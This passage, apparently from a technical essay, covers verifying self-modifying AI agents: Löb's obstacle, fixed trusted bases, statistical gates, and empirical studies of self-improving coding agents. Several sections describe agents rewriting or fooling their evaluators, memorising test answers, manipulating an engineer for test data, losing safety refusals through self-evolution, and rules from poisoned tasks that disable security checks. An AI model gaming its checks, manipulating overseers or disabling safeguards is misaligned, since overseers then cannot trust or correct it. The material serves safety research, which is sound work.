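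### Löb's theorem

Extending the gate to cover the proof checker leads to a different difficulty. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building successors very like themselves, which they called "tiling" because the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

Consider an agent that acts only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It has the chance to replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule and uses the same T. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof that the successor will act safely. The obvious argument is:

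1. The successor will do b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So anything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, but it can't establish step 2 within T.

Here □P means "T proves P". Step 2 requires T to prove □P → P whenever P is a statement that some action is safe. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves □P → P only if T also proves P. This holds for any system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check.

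To see why, suppose that T proves □P → P. By the same kind of self-reference that lets a program use its own text, one can construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. In words, L is the sentence "If T proves this sentence, then P." The argument then runs as follows:

1. T proves □L → □(□L → P), because L and □L → P are equivalent.
2. T proves □L → □□L, because checking a proof is a calculation that can be carried out within T.
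3. T therefore proves □L → □P. If □L → P and □L both have proofs, one can join them to make a proof of P.
4. Combining this with the assumption □P → P, T proves □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. Since L now has a proof, T proves □L.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, this gives Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

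Let P be "deleting every file is safe". The agent can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can also prove P itself. The successor might consider any action, so the agent would need to prove a statement of this form for every action. It could do so only if T already proved every action safe, and then the agent's rule would never block any action.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle, and Steunebrink suspected that it would affect the Gödel machine. An agent can still approve a successor if it can work out in advance everything the successor will do, because it can then prove each action safe separately. The obstacle arises when the successor will make choices that the agent can't foresee, which is usually why an agent would build a more capable successor.

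### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ with an added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁ can trust a successor that reasons in T₀. But every replacement uses up a level, so an agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve only ten generations of successors this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid running out of levels, although they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved.

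Another solution is to have the agent prove only that its successor will never act without a proof in T, rather than that the successor's actions will be safe. The agent can prove this from the successor's code, and the successor can do the same for the next version. The actions are then safe if T proves only true statements, which people outside the system must judge for themselves. Milawa works similarly, since each new checker needs only a proof that the original checker would accept the same conclusions. The drawback is that no version can ever adopt stronger axioms, even if it has good reasons to.

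The LessWrong wiki's page *Tiling Agents* lists further attempts, including one from 2015 that uses a logic able to tolerate contradictions and others from 2018 that assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, drop the requirement of proof. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents maximise expected utility, and an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self.

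The easiest case is an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning an action for every observation it might make. If its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, any policy that involves self-modification has the same expected utility as one that produces the same behaviour without self-modification. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a powerful agent can't work out every decision in advance, and one that did would have no later decisions to make, so the question of trusting them wouldn't arise.

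A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time without knowing what it will choose later, so it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it believes its other press will be green with probability q, it expects 10q dollars from pressing green and 5(1 − q) dollars from pressing red, so it presses red if q is below one third. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself to coordinate better.

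To prove that the agent won't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that these problems don't arise, which they describe as a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's own decisions are good. They then try assuming what they call "faith in joint argmax". Roughly, the agent expects that leaving a later choice to its later judgement will turn out at least as well as fixing that choice now.

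A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows this faith to be wrong by a small amount ε. The agent may then see an advantage of at most ε in modifying itself. Full trust requires ε to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all possible modifications together, and the proof doesn't guarantee this.

These results are of limited use for verification. The probabilities in them are the agent's own beliefs, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs can trust its later self as firmly as one with accurate beliefs. The theorems also concern what an agent prefers, but the STROBE student installs whatever the teacher orders without comparing utilities. Finally, the assumption that rewards depend only on outward behaviour would often fail in the society Jonquet and Cerri imagined, because agents there can send each other interpreters before a conversation, and one could refuse to deal with a partner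 because of its interpreter.

Researchers can also leave the obstacle unsolved. A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. The commenter thought this might make it easier to argue that the AI will have desirable properties. Most existing designs make a similar choice.

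### What existing designs hold fixed

| Design | What stays fixed | What could happen if a conversation changed it |
|---|---|---|
| STROBE student (2003) | The Scheme system and the agent's global environment | New partners might no longer meet the original interpreter |
| Student that demands proofs | The proof checker, the axioms and the requirement S | The student could install an evaluator that breaks S |
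| Gordon's rovers | The model checker and the list of changes that need no second check | A rover could add a forbidden action unchecked |
| Simplex architecture | The monitor, the switch and the rules for falling back | The learned controller could keep control in a dangerous situation |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | The scoring, the test data, the test itself and the error budget | The gate could accept a worse agent |

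Such a change doesn't invalidate earlier results. A proof remains true of the program it describes, and a statistical certificate still applies to the frozen version that was tested. But the owner has no guarantee for versions adopted after the change. If the agent can't alter the records, the owner can still find the last version that the original gate accepted and restore it.

The STROBE design protects the least, and Jonquet and Cerri left security for later work, but the underlying Scheme system still limits what a lesson can do. If the engineer leaves out every operation that deletes files, and gives the agent no other route to the disk, no teacher can make the student delete one, whatever evaluator it installs. A fixed base can therefore support a safety property, though not a competence such as broadcasting, through unlimited changes to the interpreter above it.

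### When the test itself is within reach

The trusted base of the Statistical Gödel Machine is what Wu and colleagues call a "protected verification layer". It contains the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the code that issues certificates and the record of the error budget. Candidates can't rewrite or bypass any of it, and the theorem assumes that the layer carries out the stated rules correctly. Wu and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not cover an agent that rewrites its own verifier without restriction.

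Each component protects the guarantee in a different way. For example, if a message could reset the count after every attempt, each attempt would get the first attempt's share of the error budget, 0.025. Forty useless candidates would then have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false acceptance, instead of the intended maximum of 5 per cent, assuming the tests are independent and each uses its full share.

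Giving a candidate access to the scoring does more damage. If it can mark all its own answers as correct, it will win on every task that the incumbent fails, however bad its answers are.

Suppose the gate draws tasks at random from a fixed pool, as in the photograph experiment, and the proposer has seen the whole pool. The proposer can then build a candidate that has memorised the answers. If the gate freezes the candidate before drawing the tasks, the certificate is still valid, because the candidate does score higher on that pool, but it gives no information about performance on other tasks. If the proposer can also find out which tasks the gate will draw, it can build a candidate that has memorised only those answers, and the certificate is no longer valid even for the pool.

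In a language-model agent, some of the checking can safely change as long as the final grading does not. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide a harness into four parts that the agent can rewrite. One of them checks the agent's work before it finishes a task, for instance by running a program's tests. A separate grader decides whether a new harness is better, so if the agent deletes these checks and its work gets worse, the grader can still detect the decline. Shah and Kathrotia want the grader's scripts and logs kept in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, and they list tampering with the evaluator among the recurring failures of such systems.

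Zhang and colleagues also find that current self-improving systems depend on outside verification. They cite evidence that language models often perform worse after revising their own reasoning without external feedback. One system they describe, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, does change its evaluators along with its agents, within limited periods meant to keep the target stable.

If the evaluator changes, a series of accepted changes can leave the agent worse than it started, even if every test is accurate. Suppose an agent scores 70 on test X and 70 on test Y. While the evaluator uses X, the gate accepts a version that scores 72 on X and 50 on Y. The evaluator then switches to Y, and the gate accepts a version that scores 60 on X and 55 on Y. Each accepted version scores higher than its predecessor on the test in use, but the final version scores lower than the original on both.

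Pavlovic and Pavlovic, in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, consider a more extreme case, where a system can revise both its claims and the interpretation that gives them meaning. They treat a belief as a program that makes predictions and determines how to update itself after each event. For any process their framework can describe, they construct beliefs that match its present behaviour and whose updates explain every later change, so observations can test these beliefs but never refute them.

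In the ticket dialogue, a railway agent that could redefine `price` could meet any limit the customer set. The construction shows that unfalsifiable beliefs exist. Pavlovic and Pavlovic also think automated learners are likely to end up with them, but the construction doesn't establish this.

Owners sometimes need to change the checker, because tests go out of date and gates have bugs. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument that the new test is valid, and the owner must keep counting errors against the same budget for the overall limit to hold. After ten attempts at the usual rate, only about 0.0045 of the original 0.05 is left, and the eleventh attempt is allotted 0.00038 whether or not the test has changed. The earlier certificates don't show that the agent has improved by the new standard, so the owner has to measure the agent again.

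Someone has to approve a change to the part that does the checking, and the agent can try to influence that person through conversation. Demski and colleagues list manipulating people, along with direct self-modification, among the ways an AI system might remove its safeguards. An agent that can't edit its test data can still ask an engineer who can for a copy, saying it would help fix a bug.

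## Whether past performance predicts performance after the next change

Jonquet and Cerri advised judging a self-modifying agent by the solutions that emerge. This provides a record of what earlier versions did, but the version that takes on the next task may be a different program. The record is useful only if performance carries over from one version to the next. Experiments with language-model agents now provide some data on whether it does.

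### An archive of coding agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up the Gödel machine's proofs and relied on benchmark scores instead. They started with a single coding agent, built on a 2024 language model with fixed weights, that had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Over 80 rounds, agents rewrote their own code to produce new agents. Each round had four steps:

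1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The strongest agents go on to a test with 200 tasks.

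This gate is very permissive, because a new agent only has to work, not improve on its parent. The system picks each parent with a probability proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four such children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 0.3 and has none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

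On SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from Python projects, the original agent solved 20.0 per cent of the tasks and the best later agent 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed, and compared the best scores (the Polyglot figures here are for a sample of 50 tasks):

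| How the system makes new agents | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive can modify itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Only the best agent so far modifies itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent modifies itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row is closest to ordinary use, in which an agent has one current version and each change builds on it. The system in that row gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. The rise to 50 per cent therefore shows that a search through many versions can find a good one, but it is much weaker evidence that the next change to a particular version will be good.

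Every parent agent could edit code, but only 51.3 per cent of the agents the full system generated on SWE-bench still could. Even in the line that led to the best agent, two agents scored lower than their parents.

The best score in an archive also tends to overstate the agent's ability. The winner scored 38.0 per cent on the Polyglot sample but only 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Some loss of this kind is to be expected when an agent is selected for having the highest of many noisy scores.

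Zhang and colleagues also swapped the language model inside their finished agents. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, with the same model, the original agent scored 35.6 per cent and the agent evolved on that benchmark scored 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models, but the SWE-bench result supports this much better than the Polyglot result does.

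### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring parents on the assumption that agents that are good at coding are also good at improving their own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that the system's progress depends on this assumption, and describes agents that can also rewrite the procedure that generates improvements.

While developing the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Wang and colleagues compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants, using finished family trees from several systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's trees, the correlation was 0.285 on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. For SICA, another coding agent that rewrites itself, it was 0.444 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.274 on Polyglot. Squared, these correlations mean that an agent's own score accounts for between 8 and 20 per cent of the variation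 in its best descendant's score.

The true link could be stronger or weaker than the measured one. Chance variation in the scores hides part of any real relationship. But these systems produce more descendants from high-scoring agents, and the best of many descendants tends to beat the best of a few. This would create some correlation even if ability weren't inherited at all.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its whole family, pooling the task attempts of the agent and all its descendants:

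rating = successes / (successes + failures).

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 18 each. Agent B solves 24, and its children solve 33 and 36. A's own score is higher, but its family's rating is 66/180, or 37 per cent, while B's is 93/180, or 52 per cent. The system would be more likely to pick B as the next parent.

These ratings had correlations of 0.778 and 0.626 with the best descendant's score. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues calculated the ratings without the agent's own results or the branch that contained the best descendant. The results of earlier changes in a family are therefore a fairly good guide to the results of other changes in it. But an agent with no descendants has no such record, so its rating is just its own score.

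Better predictions did not lead to clearly better agents in the main comparison. Starting from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced one that solved 34 after 800 task attempts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine produced one that solved 32. SICA's best agent solved 30, but its run hit repeated errors after 360 attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's two-task lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine could easily be luck. Its shorter computing time is more impressive, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231. A longer run on 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The resulting agent also beat the original, by 40.1 per cent to 34.8, on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used.

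An agent can score higher after a change and still be unable to improve further. Cai and colleagues define an agent's reachability, P, as the probability that one attempt at a change meets a set target. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)^N. If P is 0.02, that chance is 18 per cent for ten attempts. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a successful first change raises the agent's score but reduces P to zero for all later changes. This case doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

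*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) suggests one reason individual changes are so unreliable. In earlier systems, each change usually responds to one agent's failure on one task, which may be a poor guide to what would help in general. The Mendel Gödel Machine compares results across several tasks and lines of descent before making a change.

### Harness edits that had to pass a test

A stricter gate should make the next version more predictable. In *Self-Harness*, the model sorts its failures into groups with a common cause and proposes several small edits to its harness, each aimed at one group. The gate then tests every edit on two sets of tasks. The model has seen records of its attempts on the "held-in" set but not on the "held-out" set. If ΔI and ΔO are the changes in the number of successes on the two sets, the gate accepts an edit when

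ΔI ≥ 0, ΔO ≥ 0 and at least one of them is above 0.

The experiments covered three models on three benchmarks: command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0), bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) and everyday jobs that involve several apps (AppWorld). In all nine combinations, the final harness did better than the first on both sets. The held-out scores were:

| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
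|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 23.8% → 38.1% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.8% → 40.9% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld | 45.6% → 55.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The gate used the held-out scores to choose the edits, which makes nine improvements out of nine less impressive. It rejected any edit that lowered the measured held-out score, but an edit that only moved scores up or down at random would still pass about a quarter of the time, by being lucky on both sets. The smallest gain in the table, for GLM-5 on SWE-bench, is one more success in 66 attempts. The largest, from 41.1 to 77.8 per cent over 180 attempts, is too big to be luck. Some of the edits clearly helped, but the study doesn't establish how well the final harnesses would do on tasks that weren't used to choose them.

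When several edits pass in the same round, the published algorithm merges them and adopts the result without first comparing it with the current version. Edits that help separately can interfere with each other. For example, one edit might shorten a program's output to save space, removing an error message that another edit relies on.

Shah and Kathrotia did keep some tasks entirely separate. Of their 60 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, 40 came from sympy, a symbolic mathematics library, and 20 from django, a web framework. The system developed its changes on 12 sympy tasks and checked them on eight more. Shah and Kathrotia then froze each harness and tested it on the other 20 sympy tasks and on the 20 tasks from django, which the system had never worked on. They also moved the frozen harnesses from Gemini 3.8 Flash to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon.

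| Harness | Flash, sympy | Flash, django | Argon, both projects | Tokens per task (Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 40 | 114,800 |
| Original with added written rules | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 40 | 60,500 |
| Complete rewrite, no gate | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 40 | 451,600 |
| One part changed at a time, with a gate | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 15 of 40 | 46,700 |

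A rise from 2 to 16 successes in 40 is strong evidence that the gated changes helped, and they helped as much on the unfamiliar project as on the familiar one. The original harness was very poor, though, so there was plenty of room for improvement. With Flash, the complete rewrite solved one more task than the gated method, although the paper presents the gated method as better. The gated method's clear advantage was that its harness used about a tenth as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

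A plausible change can turn out badly, as the written rules show. The first rule told the agent never to finish without making and testing a change. On the django tasks, the number of runs that ended without such a test then rose from three out of 20 to six. That is a small increase, but the rule plainly didn't work. A later version of the harness enforced a similar rule in code, and no run with Flash ended that way.

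### Evidence of decline

An agent's benchmark scores can rise while something the benchmark doesn't measure declines. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code in a separate test. With the saved strategies in its input, it refused 54.4 per cent. Adding an instruction to treat the strategies as references and decide independently raised refusals only to 66.9 per cent.

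An agent's refusals of harmful requests fell similarly, from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, after a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging its workflow to improve its results on ordinary coding exercises. The final workflow looked harmless because it only generated three answers and combined them into one. But the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. A developer would not easily have predicted the decline from the coding scores or a quick reading of the workflow.

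These results concern a safety property, and an agent that refuses less may be as competent as ever. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied competence in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* They built a workflow for simple customer-service tasks and then let two copies adapt to harder ones. One copy adapted freely, while the other had instructions to preserve the behaviour that had worked before. GPT-5.1 made the changes to both copies. Afterwards, the copy that adapted freely solved 41.8 per cent of the simple tasks and 23.9 per cent of the hard ones, while the copy with instructions solved 52.8 per cent and 33.4 per cent.

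This comparison shows that the preserving instructions helped, but it doesn't include a score for the workflow before it adapted, so we can't tell how much either copy lost. Yu and colleagues tracked one ability over time in their test of saved skills. As an agent moved from algebra to other branches of mathematics, its score on algebra problems kept falling. The agent could keep only a limited number of skills, and new ones displaced the old.

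They also offer a mathematical account of such losses. Suppose an agent's settings are the best possible for its old tasks, and a change moves them a small distance η in the direction g that helps with the new ones. The loss on the old tasks then grows by about

(η²/2) gᵀHg,

where the matrix H describes how sharply performance on the old tasks worsens in each direction. Doubling the size of the change quadruples the damage, and a change in a direction that doesn't matter to the old tasks does almost none. The formula suits small adjustments to a model's weights. It is a loose analogy at best for a rewritten prompt or interpreter, where replacing one word can change everything.

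Changes also seem to become less reliable as an agent improves. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) followed individual questions through repeated revisions of agents' memory systems. A revision took effect only if it raised the score on a development set. The first few rounds repaired many wrong answers. After that, repairs became rarer, but revisions kept breaking correct answers. In all but two settings, late revisions broke at least as many answers as they repaired.

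Unlike most of the others, that study also tests the same system repeatedly without any edit. This control matters because a language model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose six of an unchanged agent's 100 answers go from right to wrong between two runs and six go from wrong to right. If a revision then appears to break nine answers and repair nine, it is probably responsible for only about three of each.

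Performance doesn't always decline after a change. In *Mem²Evolve* (2026), agents that started with memories from some of a benchmark's tasks did better on the remaining tasks than agents without them, on every benchmark tried. Most of the benefit came from a small number of memories. But the memories and the tests came from the same benchmark, where one would most expect past experience to help. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits of dozens of releases in which manual harness changes, too, often made agents worse at earlier tasks.

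### Change through conversation

Most of these agents changed in response to benchmark tasks, whereas the STROBE student changes because of what a partner tells it. The nearest equivalent is a simulation by Shao and colleagues, in which a customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and saved its actions and the ratings it received. The researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds.

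The agent's behaviour was stable in tests up to round 50, but its safety had collapsed by round 60. The logs record that between those rounds it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from then on associated refunds with good ratings. A single conversation was apparently enough to change how it treated later customers, and the earlier test results contained no sign that this would happen.

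In another experiment, models that trained themselves on their own data became less safe gradually, over 200 training steps, so early measurements would have helped predict later ones. How well past performance predicts future performance therefore seems to depend on how an agent changes. However, the refund experiment was a single run with ten test requests, so it can show that a sudden collapse is possible but not how common such collapses are.

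A more controlled experiment kept the models and requests the same and varied only what the agents remembered. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, each with a set of remembered experiences and a new request. None of the seven models responded unsafely without the memories, but with them an average of 71.8 per cent of responses were unsafe. In one case, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had earned good feedback told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. The researchers designed the memories to mislead, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary conversations would have this effect.

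Some partners will also mislead an agent on purpose. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a few poisoned training tasks led a coding agent to write permanent rules into its harness. Those rules switched off security checks in later, harmless work.

An agent can also get worse during a long conversation without any self-modification. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so many harnesses shorten the history as it grows. Shah and Kathrotia list the loss of users' constraints among the failures this causes. For example, a customer might set a limit of €100 at the start and receive an offer of €150 two hours later. If the harness only dropped the limit from the history, the agent will respect price limits again in its next conversation, but if the agent saved a note that price limits are flexible, the problem will recur with every customer. The STROBE student doesn't forget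 this way, because its definitions stay in its environment however long the conversation lasts.

To separate the two effects, an engineer can copy the agent at the end of a conversation and test it under four conditions:

| | Keep the saved changes | Remove the saved changes |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | Both effects | Effect of the long conversation |
| Start a new conversation | Effect of the lasting changes | The original agent |

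A study that tests agents solely at the end of long conversations can't tell which of the two effects it has measured.

### What an observation supports

Observed performance best predicts later performance when the agent is frozen and its new tasks resemble those in the test. Shah and Kathrotia's frozen harnesses worked on a new project and with a new model, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent improved on tasks outside its search. Such evidence is weaker if the same tasks were used to choose the version, as the Polyglot results show. Even a score from fresh tasks covers only what the test measures, so the SWE-bench results of Shao and colleagues' coding agent did not show that it had become less likely to refuse to write harmful code.

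Predictions about an agent's descendants are much less reliable. An agent that can edit code may produce one that can't, and its own score accounts for only a small part of how well its best descendant will do. A gate helps by rejecting many bad changes. The statistical gates described earlier can also guarantee an error rate, but they need many more trials. However, the drift construction of Moser and colleagues showed that a gate can protect only what it measures.

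The evidence is weakest for an agent that each user changes differently. Suppose 1,000 people each teach their own copy of the same agent. After a month, there are 1,000 different agents, and most have no test results of their own. Results from other copies can still help if the tested copies are a fair sample, just as an insurer can estimate how many drivers will have accidents even though no two drive alike. But the owner of a copy learns only how often such copies fail and still can't tell whether hers will.

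That reasoning weakens Jonquet and Cerri's argument from the variety of conversations, but it doesn't justify their reliance on observation. In the society they imagined, agents also teach each other, so one bad lesson can spread to many copies, just as one flood can damage every house an insurer covers in a town. Failures would then come in clusters, so past successes, even averaged over a calm period, would be a poor guide to the next task.

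### An experiment with many copies

No study described here measures how well a conversational agent's past results predict its results after further conversations. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) comes closest in its design, though its agents learn from a series of tasks, not from different users. It tests ten kinds of agent before they learn anything and after each of five opportunities to update. The tests cover gains on new tasks, losses on earlier ones, and whether an agent revises an outdated rule.

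An experiment on how conversation changes an agent could start with 300 identical copies of it. Each copy would have its own series of 50 conversations with simulated users, drawn at random from a specified population that includes careless and hostile users. After every ten conversations, the researchers would duplicate each copy and test the duplicate in a new conversation, so that the original couldn't learn from the test. They would test whether the agent had learned what the users tried to teach it, whether it could still do what it could at the start, and whether it took any actions it must never take.

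The experiment would need two control groups. One group of copies would have the same conversations but be unable to save anything, to show whether the lasting changes caused any difference. The other would have no conversations and only take the tests repeatedly, to show how much scores vary by chance.

The researchers would then predict each copy's next test score in three ways: from its own last score, from the average of the other copies' scores, and from an inspection of what it had changed since its last test. If a copy's own score predicted no better than the average, its past successes would be worthless as evidence about that copy in particular. If the inspection predicted best, examining the changes would be more informative than observing the agent's performance.

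The tests would have to be large enough to reveal a link between performance before and after a change. With 100 fresh tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points. If the copies' true abilities also had a standard deviation of 5 points, half the variance in scores would be noise. Scores from two successive tests would then correlate at only about 0.5, even if no copy's ability had changed. With 400 tasks per test, the correlation would be about 0.8.

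To detect sudden collapses like the one in the refund simulation, testing many copies matters more than running long tests. If 5 per cent of copies collapse at some point, researchers need to test 59 copies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one collapse, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If only one copy in 1,000 collapses, they need about 3,000.

Five rounds of 100 tasks for 300 copies come to 150,000 runs, not counting the control groups or the conversations. That is fewer than the 227,000 runs the statistical gate needed for ten attempts at a five-point gain. The results would apply only to the simulated users, so the researchers would also have to check a sample of copies that real people had taught.
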